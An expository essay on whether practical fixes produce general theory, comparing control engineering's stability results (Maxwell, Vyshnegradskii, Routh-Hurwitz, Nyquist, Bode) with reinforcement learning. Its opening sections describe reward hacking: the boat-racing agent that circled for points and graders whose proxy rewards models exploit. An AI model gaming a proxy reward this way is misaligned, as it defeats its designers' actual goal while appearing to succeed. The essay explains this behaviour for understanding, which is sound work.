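# Do practical fixes to AI systems produce a general understanding of AI objectives?

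## The question and how to judge an answer

A governor is the part of a machine, classically a steam engine, that keeps its speed nearly constant. If an engineer makes a governor act more and more strongly, the speed generally stops settling at some point, and the machine begins to jerk back and forth. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described this motion in *On Governors* (1868) as "increasing in violence". *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI, reports a different sort of failure. A program that OpenAI researchers had trained on a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, without finishing the race.

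Engineers can repair the governor by weakening it or adding friction, and they can repair the game by changing what earns points. They may not learn from this whether a machine with a different design will fail in the same way, and it is unclear whether many such repairs lead to a general understanding of why these systems fail.

In control engineering, the design of systems that regulate themselves, repairs and theory have a long shared history. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution*, the steam-engine governor gave rise to control theory. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that produced the boat program, has a shorter history of systems that exploit badly stated goals and developers who correct them. Companies that sell AI systems have commercial reasons to fix the failures their customers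 notice. If those fixes add up to a theory of objectives, the understanding comes as a by-product of ordinary product work. Otherwise, someone has to look for the theory separately.

### Feedback and stability

*Feedback* means correcting a system by measuring its output and acting on the error. For example, a household thermostat turns the furnace on when the room falls a little below the set temperature and off when it rises a little above, which keeps the temperature cycling in a narrow band around the setting. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, define the term more broadly, as two or more changing systems that influence each other. They warn that this mutual influence makes reasoning from cause to effect circular, and that engineers need formal methods because intuition often misleads them.

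The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, quantifies the benefit using a car with its cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. If the controller ignores the speedometer and holds the throttle at the angle that gives 65 on a flat road, a hill with a 1% grade slows the car by 5 miles per hour. If the controller instead uses the speedometer reading and opens the throttle by 10 degrees for each mile per hour of error, the same hill slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per hour, 101 times less. The drawback is that the car runs about 0.6 miles per hour slow even on a flat road, because this controller opens the throttle only in response to an error.

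The strength of the response to a given error is the *gain*. More gain makes the remaining error smaller, up to a point. A public-address amplifier turned up too far squeals, because the microphone picks up the loudspeakers and the amplifier sends the sound round again. The squeal is a failure of *stability*, the property that a disturbed system settles again instead of oscillating ever more widely. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to Åström and Murray's book, defines stability more formally as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. Some machines are unstable by nature, like the two-wheeled Segway, which falls over when its control is off, while others become unstable because somebody added feedback. The arithmetic for the car cannot show instability caused by feedback, because it leaves out time and compares only the car's final speeds.

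### Rewards, proxies and graders

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a system by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. A commuter with a new job does something similar when she tries several routes and gradually comes to favour the quick ones. Her *policy* is the rule by which she chooses a route, perhaps the bridge on dry days and the tunnel in the rain. A person can write a policy, or a system can learn one. Her *reward* is the number that measures her success, for instance minus one for every minute on the road. According to Sutton and Barto's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on RL, this kind of learning is distinctive because nobody tells the learner which action was correct and because an action may affect rewards that arrive much later.

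RL closely resembles control. Sutton and Barto formalise RL as optimal control of a process that the learner only partly knows. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they explain that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" for what engineers call the "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal". A trained RL system is in this sense a controller whose rule came from experience. But a thermostat acts on an error, the difference between the room's temperature and the target, whereas an RL system receives only a score, which doesn't indicate what action would have been better.

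Scores are also hard to choose, because designers can seldom measure what they care about. For example, a teacher wants her pupils to learn and gives marks for homework. The mark is a *proxy reward*, the measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. The teacher is the *grader*, which in RL means the program, model or person that assigns the reward during training. A pupil who copies a classmate's answers gets the mark without learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain the same behaviour in machines. The behaviour is often called *reward hacking*, which means obtaining a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues call it specification gaming, after the *specification*, the formal statement of what a system should achieve, such as a reward function or a list of requirements.

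*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of graders now used for language models, including reward models that developers fit to people's preferences, AI models that act as judges, and programs such as unit tests and mathematics checkers. In the paper's notation, r\*(x, y) is the true worth of answer y to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) is the score used in training. The reward is a faulty proxy, or misspecified, whenever r̃ fails to preserve the order in which r\* ranks the answers.

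A checker can give inaccurate scores and do no harm if it ranks answers in the right order. For example, one that marks every answer five points too high still puts the best answer first. But a checker that is right about nearly everything can do a great deal of harm if it gives its highest mark to one kind of worthless answer, once training leads the model to that answer. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when training shifts a model towards answers that raise r̃ and lower r\*. Developers need a proxy because nobody can observe r\* directly, and for the same reason they cannot measure the proxy's error by subtracting one number from the other.

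### Settling, and pursuing the right thing

Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini retell a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who had to control a batch's temperature by hand. His instructions were to keep "that reading" below 300 degrees. On a routine tour, the supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the employee holding the thermometer under a cold tap. They got out just before the batch exploded.

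His work was sound by the standards of stability. The reading had drifted up, he acted on the error, and the reading came back down. But the reading was the wrong thing to control. Whether a system settles and whether it pursues the right thing are separate questions, and an engineer can succeed at either one while failing at the other. The governor that swings wildly has a suitable objective, constant speed, but cannot hold it, and rewording the objective would not have steadied it. The boat program did settle, but into going in a circle, and damping would not have brought the boat to the finish line.

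Control engineers make a related distinction when they list their goals. FBSwiki distinguishes the stability of the whole loop from its "desired behavior", such as a quick response to a change in operating conditions. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini call stability an absolute requirement and list separately the goal that the output should follow a command signal, which somebody still has to choose. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sees the same division of labour in several fields and calls it the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Control theorists supply a cost function for the machine to minimise, and RL researchers supply a reward for it to maximise.

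The second question is less settled than RL's formal idea of a goal may make it appear. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns the form of a goal and doesn't ensure that a particular number is the right one. In their chess example, a program rewarded for taking pieces as well as for winning may find a way to take pieces even though it loses the game.

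A better learning method does not close the gap either. Krakovna and colleagues separate the design of the learning algorithm from the design of the reward, and observe that improving the algorithm can expose flaws in the reward that were previously harmless. A weak algorithm may miss a loophole in the reward and do roughly what the designers wanted, while a stronger one may find it.

The distinction is sometimes unclear. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against a wall with the thermostat on its other side, and when dinner is baking on a cold day, he freezes in his study. This could be described as a poor objective or a poor sensor. The thermostat regulates the temperature at one spot on one wall as a proxy for the comfort of the house, so control engineers have also had to worry about proxies from the start.

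Time also connects the two questions. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Watching the results is a form of feedback that lets people correct a badly chosen objective, but only if they see the results in time. Wiener argued that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its builders need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the purpose they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

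This limits what the history of the governor can prove, because even a complete theory of stability might add nothing to our understanding of how to choose objectives. A fair comparison with RL also has to examine how control engineers decided what their systems should do, and whether they found any theory for making that decision.

### Patches, theories and four tests

Most of the repairs in both histories came out of *capability-driven work*, which people do to make a system perform or sell rather than to understand it for its own sake. One example is James Watt's adaptation of the governor to the steam engine; the textbook describes him as a practical man who did no theoretical analysis of it. The term refers to the motive for the work, not its quality. People with this motive may overlook behavior they didn't intend. Maxwell remarked that inventors naturally focus on how they mean a machine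 to act, and so tend not to notice the other motions it is capable of.

A *local patch* is a change that removes one observed failure and gives no reliable information about others. For example, the author with the cold study can fix his problem by resetting the thermostat whenever the oven is on, but this doesn't help a neighbour whose thermostat hangs near a fireplace. A *general theory* is a result that covers a stated class of systems, predicts failures not yet seen, guides design and specifies where it stops applying. Many results fall between the two, so it is more useful to ask four separate questions about each result than to ask whether it counts as a theory.

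1. Does the result cover a class of systems that its authors stated in advance? Without this condition, anyone can rescue a result after a failure by announcing that it was never about that sort of system.
2. Does it predict failures before anyone sees them? Explaining a failure afterwards is much easier, and several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
3. Does it give a design rule? A builder should be able to work out what to change, and ideally by how much.
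4. Does it establish what cannot be done? A proven limit saves builders from searching for a design that does not exist, and shows them which assumption they would have to give up to get further.

The tests of coverage, prediction, design and limits were chosen for this comparison, and others could reasonably choose different ones. A result may pass some and fail others. For example, a proof that no proxy of a certain kind is safe could pass the limits test but fail the design test, because it doesn't tell a developer what to build. A rule of thumb could guide design very well for years and still fail the coverage test if nobody knows which systems it applies to.

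The cruise control shows how the tests work, and how much depends on the use to which people put a result. Write r for the speed setting, w for the grade of the hill in per cent, and K for the controller's gain, which was 10 in the example above. The algebra then gives a steady error of

(r + 5w) / (1 + 10K).

The formula covers any car whose speed responds to throttle and hill in these fixed proportions, and changing the constants extends it to other machines that respond in the same linear way. It predicts the error on hills that nobody has driven. For example, at a setting of 65, a 2% grade will leave the car about 0.74 miles per hour slow. Engineers can use it in design, since it shows that doubling a large gain roughly halves the error. It also shows that no finite K brings the effect of the hill to zero. Later inventors eliminated the remaining error in governors with mechanisms that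 add up the error over time and keep correcting until none is left. This doesn't refute the result, which covers only controllers that respond just to the error of the moment.

The formula passes all four tests as a result about steady speed, but it badly fails the prediction test as a result about stability. The formula includes no drawback to a higher gain, so an engineer who relied on it alone would keep raising K and could end up with a car that repeatedly speeds up and slows down.

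## Unstable governors and the first general stability test, 1840 to 1895

Early in the nineteenth century, governors with a high gain made some steam engines speed up and slow down in a regular rhythm, which engineers call *hunting*. In 1868 mathematicians worked out when this happens in simple machines, and by 1877 they had done the same for machines of any complexity, but most engineers didn't hear of these results for decades.

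### How a governor works and why it hunts

A centrifugal governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which the engine spins around an upright shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens. In a letter of May 1788, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton described a similar device that controlled the gap between millstones. *A Brief History of Automatic Control* (Bennett, 1996) reports that the first governor began operating on an engine early the next year. The partners did not patent it and tried to keep it secret. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, dates the first copy to 1793, and within ten years governors had spread throughout England.

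The engineer William Siemens explained hunting in *On Uniform Rotation* (1866). It starts when part of the load comes off the engine and the flywheel begins to accelerate. The governor's balls cannot move the valve until their extra centrifugal force overcomes the friction in the valve and its connections. By then the engine is running much faster than the new valve position requires, so the governor closes the valve too far. The engine then slows too much, the governor opens the valve too far, and the speed fluctuates several times before it settles, if it settles at all.

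### Workshop remedies

Three common complaints about the governor were that it hunted, responded slowly, and never quite brought the speed back to its old value after a change of load. Siemens thought "governor" was the wrong name for a device that could only moderate changes in speed. Inventors responded with thousands of patents. Charles Porter's governor of 1858 ran much faster than Watt's and so had more force to move the valve. Thomas Pickering (1862) and William Hartnell (1872) used springs to get high speeds from a smaller device. Other builders added a dashpot, a damper that resists quick movements much more than slow ones.

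Siemens and his brother Werner had gone further in 1843 with their "chronometric" governor. A separate pendulum rotated at a constant rate, and gearing compared the engine's speed with the pendulum's. The valve kept moving as long as the two differed, so no permanent error remained. To keep the pendulum's own speed constant, they used up its surplus power through friction, or with a fan that dipped into a bath of mercury. Siemens admitted that the governor needed delicate adjustment and frequent attention. Other inventors also built governors without a permanent error, and Bissell notes that these often had stability problems. Removing the error had made stability worse, and nobody could calculate the trade-off between them.

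About 75,000 governors were in use by 1868, according to Åström's lecture slides *Governors and Stability Theory*. That gave engineers plenty of experience to learn from, but it didn't transfer easily. Even in 1903, W. Welbury, who built engines for electric generators, told his colleagues in *The Speed Regulation of Steam Engines, Stationary and Marine* that two generating sets made from the same patterns might each run well, but that swapping their governors would probably cause trouble. The builder had adjusted each governor until its own engine ran well, so each adjustment was a local patch.

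### Airy's telescope and Maxwell's coil

The first serious analyses came from people who needed very steady rotation for science. Astronomers, for example, have to turn a telescope slowly to keep it on a star as the Earth rotates. George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, studied a governor for this purpose in 1840 and showed that the feedback could make the drive unstable. He and the French engineer Poncelet, who had written on governors in 1826 and 1836, could both describe the motion with differential equations but had difficulty finding the conditions under which it would settle. Airy did state conditions in 1851, but so tersely that Bennett finds it impossible to tell how he reached them. For the Greenwich observatory's great equatorial telescope, Airy used a drive with Siemens's chronometric governor, which survives as Royal Museums Greenwich's *Sidereal drive*. This better device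 gave him steady motion, but it's unclear whether his mathematics helped.

Maxwell and Fleeming Jenkin were measuring the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, with a spinning coil whose speed had to stay constant. They needed a governor to control the speed, and the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* shows Jenkin's design. When the shaft ran too fast, weights pressed outward against a ring, which turned and tightened a brake.

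Airy's equation had been nonlinear, and he could not solve it. In *On Governors*, Maxwell considered only small departures from steady speed. Over a small range a curve is nearly a straight line, so the equations become linear. If x is the departure from steady motion, a typical governor obeys

x‴ + a₁x″ + a₂x′ + a₃x = 0,

where each prime marks a rate of change and the constants depend on the masses, frictions and strengths of the parts. Trying x = e^(st) as a solution turns each prime into a factor of s and leaves the *characteristic equation*:

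s³ + a₁s² + a₂s + a₃ = 0.

Its roots determine how a disturbance changes over time. A real root gives a disturbance that dies away if the root is negative and grows if it is positive. A pair of complex roots σ ± iω gives an oscillation whose size changes as e^(σt), so it shrinks if σ is negative and grows if σ is positive. The machine is therefore stable exactly when every root has a negative real part. The remaining problem was to determine stability from the coefficients, without solving the equation.

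Maxwell solved it for the third degree. For Jenkin's governor his condition amounts to

(Y/B)(F/M + Y/B) > G/B.

Here M and B are the inertias of the main shaft and the ring, F is how strongly the weights drag the ring, Y is the fluid friction on the ring, and G is the strength of the brake. A stronger brake only raises the right-hand side, so it always brings the machine closer to instability. Without fluid friction the left-hand side is zero, so no brake can make the machine stable.

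Maxwell wrote that he could not completely determine the stability conditions "for equations of a higher degree than the third", as quoted in the University of Illinois' *Routh–Hurwitz Criterion*, and he hoped mathematicians would work on the remaining cases. Bennett credits him with solving the fourth degree as well.

### The third-degree test

Maxwell's paper omits the derivation, but it needs only school algebra. Every cubic with real coefficients has at least one real root, so it can be factored as

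s³ + a₁s² + a₂s + a₃ = (s + a)(s² + bs + c).

The roots all have negative real parts exactly when a, b and c are all positive. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

a₁ = a + b, a₂ = ab + c, a₃ = ac.

If a, b and c are positive, then so are the three coefficients. A little more algebra gives

a₁a₂ − a₃ = b(a² + a₂),

so a₁a₂ must also be greater than a₃. The argument works in the other direction too. Suppose that the coefficients are positive and a₁a₂ > a₃. Then b is positive, by the last equation. The real root −a has to be negative, because a cubic with positive coefficients cannot equal zero when s is zero or positive. So a is positive, and since ac is positive, c is too. The test for the third degree is therefore

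a₁, a₂, a₃ > 0 and a₁a₂ > a₃.

Suppose a regulator keeps moving a valve as long as an error remains, and two other parts of the machine respond with lags of one time unit and half a time unit. If K measures the strength of the correction, the characteristic equation is s³ + 3s² + 2s + K = 0. The test requires K > 0 and 3 × 2 > K, so the machine is stable only when K is between 0 and 6.

| K | Roots | What a disturbance does |
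|---|---|---|
| 1.875 | −2.5 and −0.25 ± 0.83i | Each swing is about 15% as large as the one before |
| 6 | −3 and ±1.41i | It oscillates steadily, about once every 4.4 time units |
| 24 | −4 and 0.5 ± 2.40i | Each swing is about 3.7 times as large as the one before |

At K = 6 the cubic factors as (s + 3)(s² + 2), so the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. Above K = 6, an engineer who responds to the swings by strengthening the correction makes them worse.

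The result depends heavily on the model. If the engineer leaves out the half-unit lag because it seems too short to matter, the equation becomes s² + s + K/2 = 0, whose roots have negative real parts for every positive K. In the simplified model, the machine never hunts, however strong the correction, but the real machine starts to hunt when K reaches 6.

### Vyshnegradskii's steam engine

Ivan Vyshnegradskii, the director of the Technological Institute in St Petersburg and later Russia's finance minister, began with an ordinary steam engine. He published a summary in Paris in 1876 and full versions in Russian, German and French over the next three years. According to a bookseller's note on the Paris summary (The Science Bookstore, *An early and significant paper in the history of information theory*, 2012), he did not know of Maxwell's paper, and he left dry friction, the kind that makes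 a joint stick, out of his model.

His equation was also a cubic. By rescaling the variables, he reduced it to φ³ + xφ² + yφ + 1 = 0, so that two numbers, x and y, could describe any engine of this type. The third-degree test then becomes xy > 1 for positive x and y. He drew a chart on which each engine was a point, so an engineer could see whether a disturbance would die away and whether it would oscillate.

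In physical terms, the condition that Åström gives amounts to

bJν > m,

where b is the fluid friction in the governor, J is the inertia of the flywheel, m is the mass of the balls, and ν is the "nonuniformity", the amount by which the steady speed drops for each unit of added load. Four design rules follow. Heavier balls harm stability, and so do less friction, a lighter flywheel and a smaller nonuniformity.

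The rule about nonuniformity describes a tradeoff that the cruise-control formula left out. Inventors had spent decades trying to remove the permanent drop in speed, which they saw as a fault. Vyshnegradskii's condition shows that in a Watt-type governor this drop helps to keep the machine stable, and that an engineer who reduces it has to compensate with more friction, a heavier flywheel or lighter balls.

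### Routh, Stodola and Hurwitz

A prize competition produced the general answer Maxwell had wanted. The subject of Cambridge's Adams Prize for 1875–77 was "The Criterion of Dynamical Stability", and Maxwell was one of the examiners. Edward Routh, the most successful mathematics coach in Cambridge, won. He had published first results in 1874 and had already solved the fifth-degree case. His essay, *A treatise on the stability of a given state of motion* (1877), gives a method for equations of any degree.

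Routh's method arranges the coefficients in a table. The first two rows hold alternate coefficients, and simple arithmetic on each pair of rows gives the next. For the cubic, the first column is

1, a₁, (a₁a₂ − a₃)/a₁, a₃.

The number of sign changes down this column equals the number of roots with positive real parts. For the example with K = 24, the column is 1, 3, −6, 24, which changes sign twice, matching the two unstable roots in the table above. The same procedure works for a machine with any number of interacting quantities.

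Aurel Stodola, an engineer in Zurich, needed just such a procedure in 1893, and apparently did not know that it existed. He was studying the regulation of a high-pressure water turbine. Vyshnegradskii's method handled a third-degree model of it, but a realistic model was of the seventh degree. He put the question to his colleague Adolf Hurwitz, who, as MacTutor's *Adolf Hurwitz* recounts, had recently arrived in Zurich. Hurwitz's solution of 1895 uses determinants, numbers that one computes from square arrays of coefficients. In the statement in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Routh-Hurwitz criterion*, all the roots have negative real parts if and only if every determinant in a certain sequence is positive. For the cubic the sequence is

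a₁, a₁a₂ − a₃, a₃(a₁a₂ − a₃),

which again gives the third-degree test. Enrico Bompiani proved in 1911 that Routh's and Hurwitz's versions are the same.

Stodola used the criterion immediately and published it without proof in an engineering journal in 1894, a year before Hurwitz's own paper. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stodola, Aurel Boleslav*, he checked his results at the power plant.

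### Lyapunov's wider definition

All of these results concern small disturbances. The Russian mathematician Alexandr Lyapunov removed that restriction in his doctoral dissertation, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion* (1892). A pendulum with friction must come to rest because it keeps losing energy. Lyapunov generalised this observation by replacing energy with any function V that is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere. If V always decreases as the system moves, the system returns to rest after a disturbance. This test doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

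For example, suppose a quantity x changes at the rate −x³. Close to zero, x³ is so small that the linearised equation is x′ = 0. Its only root is zero, so the test on roots is inconclusive. With V = x², the rate of change of V is 2x × (−x³) = −2x⁴, which is negative unless x is zero, so the system is stable. In practice, it is difficult to find a suitable V, and the method includes no general recipe for doing so.

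Researchers in Russia took up this work early, but it had little effect elsewhere for more than sixty years. Åström reproduces a 1959 statement to the US Air Force in which the mathematician Solomon Lefschetz described such methods as "almost completely ignored outside the USSR".

### Did failing machines produce the theory?

Practical fixes produced some of the general understanding of stability. The clearest case is Stodola, who had an industrial turbine to regulate, lacked the mathematics and asked for it. The general test followed within two years. Vyshnegradskii also worked directly on the engines that were giving trouble. Airy and Maxwell started from machines too, but theirs were scientific instruments, and neither was trying to improve a product.

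The connection is weaker for Routh. The obituary *Edward John Routh* (1907), signed J. L., links the prize subject to a question in physics. In the early 1870s physicists were asking whether hidden flywheels inside matter could explain its apparently steady properties, an explanation that fails if the hidden motion gradually breaks down. But Maxwell helped set the subject seven years after asking mathematicians for help with governors, so both interests probably influenced the choice.

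The work on stability also drew on astronomy. Maxwell had won the same prize in 1857 with an essay on whether Saturn's rings could be stable, in which he added small disturbances to a steady motion and asked whether they would grow. He could apply the same method to the governor. Lyapunov's earlier thesis, in 1884, was about the shapes that rotating fluids can hold in equilibrium, a problem that also comes from the study of planets and stars.

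The French mathematician Charles Hermite solved the algebraic problem in the 1850s, before Maxwell posed it, while studying the roots of equations for their own sake. According to Åström, neither Routh nor Hurwitz knew this when they began. Hermite's work is the strongest evidence against the premise, because it produced the central theorem without a failing machine to prompt it. But his result was no use for engines until people who worked with governors had shown that hunting depends on the roots of an equation.

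### How long engineers went without it

About eighty years passed between Watt's governor and Maxwell's paper, and the theory took almost as long again to reach ordinary practice. According to Bennett, *On Governors* was little noticed until the early twentieth century, and the Routh–Hurwitz test was still not widely known in the decades after 1900. Routh's results spread mainly through his textbook on dynamics, where, according to Fuller (2004), in *Routh, Edward John*, they interested German mathematicians working on spinning tops. The circle was small, and Routh had married Airy's daughter.

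There were exceptions. Cambridge seems to have taught the stability of governors from Routh's time, and the University's history of control engineering includes a question from an 1897 engineering examination. On the Continent, Max Tolle's textbook on regulating engines went through three editions between 1905 and 1922, and the later ones included Hurwitz's criterion. Stodola's work probably influenced engineers more than Maxwell's did because Stodola wrote for them, about machines they used.

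Welbury took the opposite view in 1903, calling the governor "more a subject for experiment than for mathematics". He argued that friction in one joint could upset the most careful calculation, and Vyshnegradskii had left dry friction out of his theory. Bissell names this kind of friction as a cause of hunting, so the theory omitted part of the problem that engineers had.

Welbury warned that a governor which holds the speed within 1% is liable to hunt if the flywheel is light and the load changes suddenly, and he accepted that some governors need a dashpot. These are three of Vyshnegradskii's four rules, without the algebra. He may have learned them second-hand, but he said he drew mostly on his own experience. If so, engineers had learned from a century of repairs which way to turn each adjustment, but not how far, and they still had to find the right setting on each engine.

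### The four tests

The Routh–Hurwitz test passes on coverage because it applies to any system that obeys linear equations with constant coefficients, whether mechanical or electrical. Its limits are also clear, since it excludes large disturbances, sticking joints and pure time delays. The theory did not address what speed a machine should run at. In this period, the mill owner or the astronomer chose the speed without needing a theorem.

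In principle, an engineer who knows a machine's masses and frictions can use the stability test to predict whether it will be stable before it is built. There is little evidence that anyone did this before 1895, and the best is Stodola's check at the power plant.

The general test is weakest as a design tool. Bennett objects that it is laborious, requires values for every parameter, and gives no guidance on how stable a system is or what to change in one that fails. Engineers had no convenient way to get that guidance until Harry Nyquist's test of 1932. Vyshnegradskii's inequality covers far fewer machines but is much more useful to a builder, because each letter in it stands for a part that he can make heavier, lighter or stiffer to move.

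Vyshnegradskii's result is the strongest of the period on the limits of governors. Stability requires bJν to exceed the mass of the balls, which is impossible if either b or ν is zero. Within his model, then, a Watt-type governor cannot be stable if it has no friction (b = 0) or if it holds exactly the same speed under every load (ν = 0). Anyone who wanted a constant speed had to abandon the Watt design for a mechanism that accumulated the error. The Siemens brothers had done this in 1843, without a proof that it was necessary.

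## Feedback amplifiers and the limits of feedback, 1927 to 1945

The next general results on stability came from the telephone business. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented an amplifier that used feedback to remove distortion. By 1932 Harry Nyquist of AT&T had worked out when such an amplifier is stable, and Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories then found limits on what any feedback can achieve.

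### Distortion on long telephone lines

A voice signal fades as it travels along a wire, so a long line needs amplifiers at intervals. By the 1920s AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States, was sending several conversations down one pair of wires, each in its own band of frequencies. The vacuum tubes in the amplifiers did not respond in exact proportion to the signal, which created new frequencies that interfered with the other conversations.

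According to ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, an interview from 1977, Black at first expected the distortions of successive amplifiers to partly cancel, so that 100 amplifiers would distort about ten times as much as one. His colleague Ralph Hartley pointed out that the most troublesome kind of distortion adds up in full, so 100 amplifiers would produce 100 times as much of it. Black asked Mervin Kelly, who designed the company's tubes, for a more linear tube, but after some months they concluded that nobody could make one that good.

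Kline's *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* traces Black's change of approach to a lecture he heard in 1923. Black stopped trying to prevent the distortion and looked for a way to remove it from the output. His first circuit scaled the output down to the size of the input and subtracted the input, which left only the distortion. A separate amplifier then enlarged this distortion to cancel the distortion in the output. The circuit needed such exact balances that it worked poorly in practice. On 2 August 1927, on the ferry to work, Black wrote down a better idea, the negative-feedback amplifier, on a blank page of his newspaper.

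### An amplifier with gain to spare

Black's idea was to build an amplifier with far more gain than the line needed, and to return part of its output to the input in reverse. If the amplifier multiplies a signal by μ and the feedback circuit returns a fraction β of the output, the overall amplification is

μ / (1 − μβ),

where β is negative because of the reversal. For example, μ = 10,000 and β = −0.01 give an overall amplification of about 99. If the tubes age and μ drops by half, the overall figure falls only to about 98. Distortion that arises inside the amplifier shrinks by a factor of 1 − μβ = 101, which is also the factor by which feedback reduced the effect of the hill on the cruise-controlled car. The performance now depends almost entirely on β, which engineers can set with passive parts that change very little.

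In *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, Black (1934) reports that raising the supply voltage from 240 to 260 volts changed a feedback amplifier's gain by less than 0.01 decibels, or about 0.1%. The same change would have altered a conventional amplifier's gain by about 8%. In a trial at Morristown, New Jersey, the company connected seventy of the new amplifiers in series. Black applied for a patent in 1928 but did not receive it until December 1937, apparently because the examiners thought the idea contradicted accepted theory.

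### Why amplifiers sang

Black's early amplifiers often "sang", meaning they oscillated on their own. Each stage of an amplifier shifts a signal's timing a little, generally by a larger part of a cycle at high frequencies. At some frequency the shifts may add up to half a cycle, which undoes the reversal, so the returning signal reinforces the input instead of opposing it. The governor hunted for much the same reason, because its correction arrived too late. Black found that singing usually occurred at frequencies outside the useful range, so he had to control the timing of signals at those frequencies.

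Engineers had no reliable rule for when this would happen. Nyquist (1932), in *Regeneration Theory*, examines two candidates. Let AJ stand for the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a signal, which Black wrote as μβ. Adding up the original signal and all its round trips gives

1 + AJ + (AJ)² + (AJ)³ + …

This sum has no limit if |AJ| is greater than 1, which wrongly suggests that any amplifier with strong feedback must be unstable. Engineers had working amplifiers in which |AJ| was about 100. The other method replaces the sum with 1/(1 − AJ). This formula gives sensible answers for those amplifiers, but it also gives a finite answer when AJ is +2, and real amplifiers with that value oscillate on their own. Nyquist concluded that the first method leaves out how signals build up, while the second is valid only if a steady state exists, which it does not establish.

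Black suspected a more specific rule, that an amplifier sings whenever some tone returns in step with the input and at least as strong. His experiments suggested that this rule was incomplete, and he described them to Nyquist. In May 1928, when AT&T was considering the amplifier for a new cable system, Nyquist judged Black's design rule too strict and began his own analysis.

### Nyquist's test

An engineer can carry out the test with a source of tones, some meters and a sheet of graph paper.

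1. Cut the loop at one point, feed in a steady tone and measure what comes back. Record how strong the returning tone is compared with the original, and how far its timing has shifted as a fraction of a cycle.
2. Draw the result as an arrow from the centre of the paper. The arrow's length is the ratio of the strengths and its angle is the shift, with a full turn for a full cycle. A tone that comes back unchanged gives an arrow that ends at the point 1 on the horizontal axis.
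3. Repeat this from the lowest frequency to the highest and join the tips of the arrows. The curve ends at the centre, because every real circuit stops transmitting at some frequency. Add the curve's mirror image in the horizontal axis to close it.
4. Stretch a string from the point 1 to the curve and move the free end once round the whole curve. If the string makes no net turn, the point lies outside and the amplifier is stable. Otherwise the amplifier will sing when someone closes the loop.

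The test works because a motion e^(st) can persist in the closed loop only if one trip around the loop reproduces it exactly, which means that AJ = 1 for that value of s. As in Maxwell's analysis, the motion grows if s has a positive real part. Nyquist proved that the number of turns the string makes equals the number of growing motions. Counting the turns therefore gives the same number of roots as Routh's table, but the engineer does not have to know the equation.

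One of Nyquist's examples is a feedback loop with a reversal and four identical stages, each of which weakens and delays high frequencies. At the frequency where each stage delays a tone by an eighth of a cycle, the four together delay it by half a cycle, which undoes the reversal. Each stage also reduces the tone to 1/√2 of its strength, so the four reduce it to a quarter. The amplifier is therefore stable only if the loop multiplies low frequencies by less than 4. Routh's test gives the same limit. With two such stages, the delay never quite reaches half a cycle, and in this idealised circuit no amount of gain causes singing.

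The curve can also cross the axis beyond the point 1 and loop back without enclosing it. A tone then returns in step and stronger than it began, yet the amplifier is stable. As an engineer turns up the gain of such an amplifier, it may start singing and then become stable again. Peterson, Kreer and Ware (1934) tested the criterion in the laboratory in *Regeneration Theory and Experiment*, and Black published measured curves for two amplifiers, one stable and one unstable.

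Nyquist also showed that measurements with steady tones give exactly the quantity his proof requires. Engineers could therefore test a circuit without having a formula for it or even knowing the values of its parts. The curve also shows how close the circuit is to instability, which the Routh–Hurwitz test does not. If the loop in the four-stage example multiplies low frequencies by 2, the in-step tone returns at half strength, so the gain can double before the amplifier sings. Engineers call this factor of 2 the *gain margin*. The *phase margin* is the extra delay that can be added before the loop becomes unstable, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. Bissell credits Bode with introducing both ideas for feedback, though Black recalled similar terms from his early work on two-way telephone lines.

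### Bode and the cost of feedback

In 1934 AT&T was developing a cable system that might need several hundred amplifiers, and Bode led a group of mathematicians who worked on their design. He showed that in any circuit engineers can build, how a signal's strength varies with frequency constrains its delay. As a rough rule, if the signal's strength around a loop falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in frequency, the loop delays the signal by at least a quarter of a cycle. If the strength falls a hundredfold, the delay is half a cycle, which is enough to undo the reversal.

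So a designer cannot simply cut off the loop above the band that customers use. Suppose an amplifier has a loop gain of 100 up to 40 kilohertz, the top of the Morristown band, and the designer wants a phase margin of 30 degrees. By the rough rule, the loop gain can fall only about 46-fold for each tenfold rise in frequency, so it doesn't reach 1 until about 630 kilohertz. The designer has to control the circuit over a range almost 16 times as wide as the useful one.

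Bode's other limit applies to the errors themselves. Let S(ω), the *sensitivity*, be the size of an error at frequency ω with feedback divided by its size without feedback. If S is 0.5, feedback halves the error, and if S is 2, feedback doubles it. For a system that is stable without feedback, Bode's *sensitivity integral* is

∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = 0.

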